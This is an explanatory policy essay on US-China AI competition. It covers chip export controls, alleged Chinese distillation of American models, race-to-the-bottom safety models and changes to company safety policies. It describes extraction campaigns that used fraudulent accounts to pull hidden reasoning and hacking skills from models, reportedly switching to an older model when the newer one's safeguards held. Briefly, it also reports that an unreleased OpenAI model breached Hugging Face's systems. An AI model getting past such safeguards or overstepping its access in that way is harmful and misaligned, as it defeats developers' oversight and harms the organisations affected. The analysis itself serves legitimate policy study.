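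Closing a loophole may also lead Chinese companies to get computing power in other ways. After the 2023 rules, they rented more chips abroad. After the 2026 rule, they could rent small clusters at many unconnected sites, which would be poor for training models but adequate for answering customers' questions. They could also buy more smuggled chips or ask Beijing to allow imports of H200s. A fall in rented computing power would therefore overstate the rule's effect unless analysts also counted computing power from these other sources.

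### Why sell chips to China?

Huang argues that Chinese companies without access to Nvidia's chips will buy the next-best ones, and that their money will fund Huawei's next chip. If Nvidia sold them chips somewhat weaker than its best, the US would keep China's developers writing software for American hardware and collect revenue that would otherwise go to Huawei. Huang expected the Chinese AI market to be worth $50 billion in 2026. Washington could also still threaten to cut off sales, which works only while Chinese companies depend on American chips.

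Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei mainly lacks memory and advanced chipmaking machines, rather than customers, and that another billion dollars of orders wouldn't produce either quickly. In the next few years, an Nvidia chip sold to China would mostly add to the country's supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Beijing's block on the H200 also suggests that it won't accept lasting dependence on American chips, and it would probably use any imports to keep its developers going until Chinese chips were ready.

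That reply weakens with time. Over ten years, money and experienced customers may well help Huawei's suppliers solve their problems. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is also partly a result of Washington's sudden block in 2025 on sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. A more predictable policy might have kept more Chinese companies buying from Nvidia.

### Why withhold them?

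People who favour tight controls can accept that China will build good models anyway. They care about how many experiments Chinese developers can run, how many customers they can serve and how much computing power the Chinese military can use. Having fewer chips reduces all three, even if the best Chinese model stays six months behind. If AI systems take over much of AI research, chips will also determine how many automated researchers each country can run, and the American advantage in chips will matter more.

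Critics respond that the US is using up its influence too early. Each new rule gives China, and perhaps Malaysia or Brazil, another reason to look for suppliers outside Washington's control. When Chinese chips become good enough, they argue, the US will have lost both the market and the ability to threaten a cut-off. The 2025 warning about Ascend chips suggests that American officials worry about this too.

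The disagreement is largely about timing. If the decisive years for AI come before about 2030, Huawei probably can't replace the missing chips in time, and withholding them looks like the better policy. If they come in the late 2030s, China will have had more than a decade to build its own industry, and Huang's argument becomes much stronger. So far, Washington has threatened the supply often enough to convince Beijing that it needs its own chips, but has left enough routes open for Chinese developers to keep training on Nvidia's. The US may therefore have had the drawbacks of controls without the full benefit.

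## How much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models?

A Chinese developer short of chips can save computing power by training on the answers of American models. Several companies have probably done this on a large scale, and it has probably helped them. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much, but the evidence suggests that distillation is more a useful shortcut in the later stages of training than the main source of Chinese progress.

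### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a strong model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves its answers and trains the student to write the same text. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the student gives some probability, p, to the token that the teacher wrote, and training adjusts the student to reduce the average of

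loss = −ln p

If the student gives the teacher's next token a 10 percent chance, the loss is 2.3. At 80 percent, it is 0.22.

A developer can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's answers or write training problems for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in further training.

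Student models are good at copying the style of answers, the order of steps and solutions to common tasks, because these appear in thousands of examples. They learn little about subjects the teacher rarely discusses or refuses to discuss. Long tasks are also hard to copy, because a student makes mistakes its teacher would not have made and so has few examples of how to recover from them.

The most valuable material for distillation is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which American companies now mostly hide. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which the company trained copies of one student model on a teacher's work, some with the teacher's exact reasoning and others with the summaries that customers see. The students with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After additional training, they stayed ahead only when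 they could use the most computing power tested, according to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Because all the students had a teacher, the experiment can't measure how much they gained from distillation itself.

Developers everywhere distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Researchers also learn from other companies' models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* mentions prominent early reasoning research that built on Google's Gemini. The dispute with China is about permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from using it to develop competing models.

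### What American companies and agencies allege

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained the model on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank. OpenAI repeated the charge to a House committee on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

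On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers, adding Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the list. The later figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

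| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period from people who thought they were using Kimi. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that both companies are also alleged to have trained on the replies. A company without enough chips might forward requests only to keep its service running, so the number of requests may overstate the amount of training data.

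The American government made similar accusations. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged an industrial-scale campaign that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

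The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that the agencies hedged on whether Beijing knew about the campaigns and did not say who ordered them.

The advisory also challenges DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The distilled answers were probably not expensive. At a hypothetical five cents per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would cost $7,500, and Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $7.6 million. The omission still matters because a distiller saves much more than these amounts by not paying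 for the research that produced the teacher model.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the company logged 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users and said people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign. OpenAI wasn't sure that everyone involved was working together, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

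### The replies, and what outsiders can check

The Korea Times reports that Beijing told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies answered press questions about it. In July, Moonshot had denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, after Kratsios accused it of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable.

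Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve R1. This does not amount to admitting distillation, because external data can come from many places, including public websites where people have posted ChatGPT's answers.

In an August 2026 paper, independent researchers showed that they had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, which confirmed that extraction was possible. They could not repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged their report.

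It is much harder to check who ran the accounts. Anthropic says it traced some to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but an outsider would need its logs to confirm this. The government's advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares technical evidence with the authorities. The use of Claude's answers to train a particular model is the least certain step, because Anthropic cannot normally observe what a customer does with them.

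The accusers also have interests. Anthropic supports chip controls, and it argued in February that people mistake copied progress for proof that the controls have failed. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from another Washington think tank, likewise presents distillation as a Chinese response to the shortage of computing power. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the April memo appeared weeks before President Trump's trip to Beijing. The September advisory came shortly before talks on AI security.

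Still, Claude's answers probably were collected on a large scale. The allegations are detailed, two rival companies have made them about some of the same developers, and Beijing has publicly replied by defending distillation in general without explaining the accounts.

### How much can it explain?

Billions of tokens is a small amount of data compared with the trillions used in the first and longest stage of training a frontier model. Distilled answers matter more in post-training, when the model already has broad knowledge and the developer trains it to reason, write code and use tools.

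A model's replies contain almost nothing about how it works inside. DeepSeek has published a method called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model keeps in memory while it writes. DeepSeek could not have copied this method from ChatGPT's replies. Anyone can examine it in the weights DeepSeek has released, so this part of Chinese progress is easier to verify than the accusations of distillation.

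Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation is not the major factor. In *GLM-5.3*, he tries to explain how Z.ai's August model came so close to the best public American models. Z.ai said it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and only extended the post-training, with more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Lambert says nobody can simply distil those environments or the systems needed to run them at scale.

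His own explanation is partly that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, which shortens the public lag. He says Z.ai also focuses slightly more on public benchmarks, which affect its share price, and can concentrate on a few valuable uses such as coding. He adds that American data companies sell training environments to Chinese laboratories, perhaps including some that American developers use. He also thinks Z.ai is very good at its work, and notes that it recruits from Tsinghua University.

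Anthropic's September report, published after Lambert wrote, weakens his case somewhat. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai collected 3.4 million exchanges in June and July, when it was presumably working on GLM-5.3. Those answers would have been useful in the stage of training that Z.ai credits for the model's success. Heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, doesn't rule out distillation, because the model being distilled can also write tasks and grade attempts. But several of Lambert's other reasons would still apply even if Z.ai had distilled everything it could.

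The companies' persistence is some evidence that they find Claude's answers useful. Alibaba's alleged campaign reached nearly three million exchanges a day. But at five cents each, these would cost only about $150,000 a day, so even a small improvement in its models could justify the expense.

To measure distillation's contribution properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers. No Chinese company has published such a comparison for a flagship model. Until one does, the conclusion in Just Security that Chinese efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone seems safe, but the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the strategy goes beyond the public evidence. It is plausible that distillation saves a few months of post-training, but nobody has measured this.

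### Why the models' weak spots don't settle it

Chinese models tend to do better on common public tests than on held-out tests and the hardest hacking tasks. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain this pattern in Kimi K3. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that work. Z.ai's alleged behaviour fits this explanation. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found the model's defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

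Two other explanations predict a similar pattern, but they differ in the details:

| Explanation | Where the model should be weakest |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Subjects that the teacher refuses to discuss, even when the tasks are easy |
| Less compute | Long and difficult tasks in every subject |
| Tuning to public tests | New questions, even when they are no harder than the public ones |

The results so far are mixed. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier in hacking than it was overall, the opposite of what the distillation theory predicts. UK AISI found the same model further behind on a long attack than on short hacking tasks, which fits a shortage of compute better than distillation. OpenAI warns that a student model may pick up offensive skills from harmless programming answers, because both draw on the same knowledge. If so, blocking requests for attacks would leave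 a smaller gap in the student's hacking skills than there would have to be for The Decoder's explanation to hold.

The scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell by about the same amount between a public programming test and a held-out one. Distillation could still explain both drops, because American developers often make their small models by distilling large ones.

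### The test that began in autumn 2026

If Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, they should fall behind when those answers become harder to get. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new defences had reduced the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI followed on 20 November with results from internal tests. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

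Both companies evaluated their own defences, and neither reported stopping distillation completely. A 90 percent reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic found at all three companies combined in February. Distillers can still learn from ordinary answers, or turn to a less protected model. American companies can't shut them out completely without inconveniencing paying customers, a trade-off that Toner (2026) described to a Senate committee. The agencies' advisory suggests quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers, but a company that did this would sometimes mislead innocent customers.

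A growing lag would support the accusation, and there are early signs of one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts a nine-month lag and attributes it partly to the new defences. But Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in the same season, and a loss of chips would slow them too. Tom's Hardware cites press reports that blame chips for delays at Z.ai and stronger defences for difficulties at DeepSeek.

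The answers that Chinese companies have already collected will remain useful for a while, so models released in late 2026 will be weak evidence of how well the defences work. The effects should be clearer in 2027, when the chip rule will also have started to matter.

Comparing companies may help separate the two causes. DeepSeek has been accused of distillation and is moving to Huawei's chips. ByteDance appears to rent many American chips abroad, but neither Anthropic's list of seven companies nor the agencies' list of six includes it. If DeepSeek falls further behind and ByteDance doesn't, distillation becomes the more likely explanation. The reverse would point to chips. The comparison is rough because ByteDance may have distilled without being caught and DeepSeek may struggle with Huawei's software. If neither falls behind, either distillation contributed little or companies are getting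 around the defences against it.

### If followers need a leader

If Chinese developers could only copy, an eight-month American halt would let them narrow the gap at first by learning from existing American models. They would then run out of things to copy, at or slightly below the American level. In the race narrative, Chinese developers are independent rivals who could start six months behind and overtake the Americans during the halt.

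The type of precaution also matters. If an American company spends three months testing a finished model before selling it, rivals that distill its models have to wait three months longer for access to the new one. The company may lose sales, but it loses little or none of its technical lead over a rival that relies on copying. The delay does not slow a rival that develops its models independently.

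Chinese developers copy some things and invent others. The more of their progress comes from distillation, the weaker the argument that an American pause would give China the lead. An official who calls distillation the core of Chinese AI development, and also warns that China would take the lead if America paused, has to explain how China would do so without newer American models to learn from.

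## Does belief in a close race make developers less careful?

In theory, a developer that believes a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Companies' behavior in 2025 and 2026 only partly fits this theory. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do. But OpenAI also paused some training in August 2026, soon after Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted warnings that America was losing the race.

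### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

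Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is how much the team dislikes losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it has to work out when its closest rival would try to overtake. To overtake, the rival must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so its chance of a safe win is at most just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds safely with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. Overtaking therefore pays only if

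s − Δ > s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s > Δ/e. If the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety when Δ is at least e, the rival won't try. Armstrong and colleagues give the same answer without showing the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and a rival that hates losing as much as a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.3, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.1, and would prefer a nearly 10 percent chance of success to none. With e = 0.5, the leader can raise s to 0.4 without being overtaken, because the rival's payoff is 0.2 if it stays behind and slightly less if it overtakes.

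| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Complete safety reduces capability by one unit, so Δ is the ratio of the lead to the capability lost by taking full precautions. If an American company is six months ahead and full precautions would take three months, Δ is 2 and the company can take all of them, however hostile its rival. If they would take 30 months, Δ is only 0.2. A short lead is therefore dangerous only when full precautions would take a long time relative to that lead.

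### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can become less careful when they learn more about one another. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
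| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very capable leader cuts its precautions if the second team is close. Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so in these examples the race is more dangerous when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues note that the opposite can be true when teams are less averse to losing and precautions matter more than skill.

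Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify this finding by adding luck. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. In theirs, a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If one team's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1, 77 percent at m = 6 and almost always at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, as in the original model.

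Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, which measures how much a slightly better score improves a team's chance of winning, is high. In one example with very hostile rivals, public information becomes more dangerous at about m = 6. Below that, teams that learn they are close have less reason to cut corners, because a slightly better score helps them little. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

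Whether AI is a decisive race depends on how it advances. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is another version of an existing one, and low when developers still have to find an idea that works. If AGI needs only larger versions of current models, an extra month of work might decide who builds it first. If it needs a new idea, as many of Beijing's advisers think, an extra month helps much less, and developers have less reason to skip a safety test to gain one.

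A mistaken belief can also do harm. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 but thinks it is ahead by only 0.1 will choose s = 0.1, which needlessly raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 90 percent. Albert Einstein regretted a misjudgement of this kind. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

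Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to several historical races. They interpret the missile gap as a case of private information, in which Khrushchev hoped to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete, but instead led them to build faster. Sputnik's launch showed that the Soviet Union and the United States were close, and led President Eisenhower to give the American satellite programme higher priority. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret, and no rival raced to match them. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

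### How real companies differ from the model

AI companies release new models every few months, and a company in second place can still sell its models. Companies therefore have less reason to risk everything on one launch, unless they believe the next model will bring lasting dominance.

Companies that lose the lead continue to release AI systems, so their precautions matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to include these companies' releases and find that everyone becomes less careful, because a company gains less from its own caution if a rival's carelessness can cause a disaster anyway.

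Precautions often require money or computing power as well as time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent computing overhead. If that applied to a whole training run and OpenAI had no spare chips, a six-month run would take a little over seven months. A company with spare chips could avoid most of the delay.

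The teams in the model also agree on how dangerous their work is. Real developers disagree about this, and a developer that thinks disaster is very unlikely will take few precautions even if it has no competitors.

Companies don't know exactly how far ahead they are, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Developers can also hide their best work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume that China had nothing better in private.

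Finally, the model treats each team's capability and hostility as fixed, but governments can change both. Chip controls may lengthen the American lead and so make more room for safety, which is a reason to support them. But they may also make Chinese developers more determined not to lose. If controls raised the lead (Δ) from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised hostility (e) from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

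Hostility plays an even larger role in later models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, if it is fairly weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. When the rewards of leading are high, whether the two sides can keep such a bargain depends on the gap between them.

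### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, the document that governs how it handles the most severe risks. The framework now allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards for a dangerous capability if another frontier developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

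The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 50 percent. OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still meet the condition. If every developer adopted the same clause, it would allow safeguards to fall almost to the level of the least careful company's, but no lower.

The condition about overall risk may not restrain OpenAI much. Once people can get help with an attack from one model, a second model offering the same help may add little risk. Each later developer could make the same argument, even if the extra models together made attacks cheaper or more common.

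Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, OpenAI was shortening reviews before the clause existed, so the clause may have reflected existing pressure more than it added to it.

The clause doesn't mention China or any other country, and it allows OpenAI to relax its requirements without obliging it to. If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any such change, outsiders will know when it makes one.

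### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its safety policy removed a commitment to pause development. The original policy had committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level before it had adequate protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

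Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do. The main reason given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

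When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it listed three problems that together made the old one hard to keep: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the protections that more capable models would need might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

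Only the political problem is directly about competition, because Anthropic said that policymakers had come to put competitiveness first. But competition also helps explain why Anthropic changed the pledge. If a safeguard was impossible, Anthropic could have waited until it became possible, but it might have lost customers, researchers and influence to rivals in the meantime.

Anthropic emphasized competition more when it spoke to the press. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

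The race model gives Anthropic's argument less support than one might expect. Suppose a leader with an advantage of 0.2 binds itself to complete safety, and its only rival knows this. The rival can then win with a safety level just below 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses, but the risk of disaster is about 20 percent, compared with 60 or 80 percent when both sides race.

That result depends on the rival believing the pledge, and a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did. It also depends on having only two teams. If two other companies were close behind, they might race each other as soon as the leader dropped out. In that case, Anthropic would be right that its absence would leave less careful companies to set the pace.

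Anthropic did keep some commitments. It promised to maintain or improve its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic still listed its conditional commitments as part of the policy in July 2026.

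### OpenAI pauses in August 2026

OpenAI slowed its work for safety reasons in the summer of 2026. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. When it announced this in August, its largest planned such run was still on hold, along with many research jobs related to Astra or hacking.

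Amelia Glaese, who oversees safety research at OpenAI, said people could not continue their work until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI paused a month after the alarm over Kimi K3, which suggests that belief in a close race doesn't reliably make developers careless. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, cited developments elsewhere as a reason for urgency about safety. He said the company had to prepare for the same kind of progress outside OpenAI.

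The pause also lasted only two weeks, about a twelfth of a six-month lead over China. OpenAI had other reasons to act after the breach, since another escape could have brought lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers. The episode shows that a company can stop briefly after an accident while competitors are close, but it is weak evidence about whether a company would pause for six months, or before anything has gone wrong.

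In late July OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most severe risks, and gave the work to other teams, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). This change is harder to interpret, because it could weaken safety work by leaving nobody clearly responsible for it, or strengthen it by bringing it closer to the people who train the models.

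OpenAI and Anthropic both say there are limits to what one company can do alone. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI later called for international standards for both open and closed models, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It also said that developers should not pursue AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement until they can do so safely, and it did not make that limit depend on what competitors do.

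### Stated reasons and actual causes

A company that blames competition may be telling the truth, but blaming a rival also sounds better than saying that safety had become too expensive. Amodei himself has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz, and that money could make a company less careful even if it wasn't thinking about China at all.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that developers use a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk, especially in military AI. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran who developed methods for limiting nuclear risk while the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. His example suggests that a country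 can set demanding safety standards while competing with a dangerous rival. The comparison is imperfect because this limit applied to civilian power stations, while the two countries were racing to build weapons.

Timing is a rough check on the companies' explanations. If fear of China made developers less careful, we would expect them to have cut precautions after Chinese launches that alarmed Americans.

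| Decision | Recent Chinese launch | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: OpenAI allows itself to match weaker rivals more closely | DeepSeek R1, three months earlier | Less careful |
| May 2025: Anthropic activates stronger protections for some models | DeepSeek R1, four months earlier | More careful |
| August 2026: OpenAI announces its training pause | Kimi K3, one month earlier | More careful |

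There is no consistent pattern across these three decisions, which are far too few to establish one. Anthropic activated the stronger protections under the policy it later rewrote, so an existing commitment may have limited the effect of competition for a time. Competition may have its largest effect on the many safety decisions that outsiders never hear about, such as how many days to spend testing a model.

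Internal records would provide better evidence. If they showed that managers shortened a test after seeing a competitor's results, and lengthened similar tests when they felt further ahead, that would be strong evidence that belief in a close race affected their decisions. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of that belief by randomly assigning developers different estimates of China's lag and asking each whether to delay the same release. But respondents don't lose customers by choosing to wait, so their answers might exaggerate how careful they would be.

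### Is the rival that matters Chinese or American?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their rivals differently in safety policies and in arguments about government policy:

| Document | Rival | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework, 2025 | "Another frontier AI model developer" | Explain when OpenAI may relax its safeguards |
| OpenAI's submission to the White House, 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party | Influence the AI Action Plan |
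| Anthropic's announcement of its new safety policy, 2026 | Other AI companies; no mention of China | Explain why it changed its commitments |
| Anthropic's Senate testimony, 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party | Argue for chip controls |

In a passage quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), OpenAI's submission described a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap. Anthropic makes a similar case in an essay about two possible futures for 2028.

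This difference doesn't prove that the companies are insincere about China. A safety policy has to apply to careless developers in any country, whereas anyone arguing for export controls has to name their targets. Anthropic has also given up business because of its views on China. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions.

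But American companies probably put more pressure on one another's daily safety decisions than Chinese developers do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol only 30 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, while most estimates put Chinese developers several months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for many of the same customers, researchers and investors. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and only one company in China could.

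The race model gives a rough comparison of these pressures. Suppose full precautions would delay the leader by eight months. If its rival were a Chinese developer six months behind that minded losing as much as a disaster (e = 1), the leader would choose a safety level of s = 0.75, where 1 means full precautions. If its rival were an American developer one month behind that minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), the leader would choose only 0.25. The American rival would reduce safety more than the Chinese one unless its e were below about 0.17.

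Chinese developers could still matter more for OpenAI's clause about competitors. The clause applies when another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, even if that system is months behind OpenAI's best. An open-weight model is a likely trigger because users can remove its safeguards, and Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. A Chinese release could therefore lead OpenAI to relax safeguards on an older capability while OpenAI remained far ahead overall.

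Which rival a company fears affects what governments could do to make it more careful. If a company skips a test because it fears another American company, a law requiring both to run the test removes most of its reason to skip it and doesn't need China's agreement. If the company fears a Chinese developer, the same law could increase the pressure.

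## How has the race argument changed what governments do about AI safety?

Since 2024, American politicians have used the race argument to block, repeal or soften AI safety rules, though it was rarely their only reason. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws despite the argument, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department cited the danger from China when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its most capable models.

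### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required a developer that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued if the model caused a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 had warned that the bill would help China, most directly on a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for. Governor Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when a smaller one used in a high-risk setting could be just as dangerous. He also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and OpenAI had warned that engineers might leave the state. Fear of losing companies to other states,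 such as Texas, might have led him to veto the bill even if China had no AI industry.

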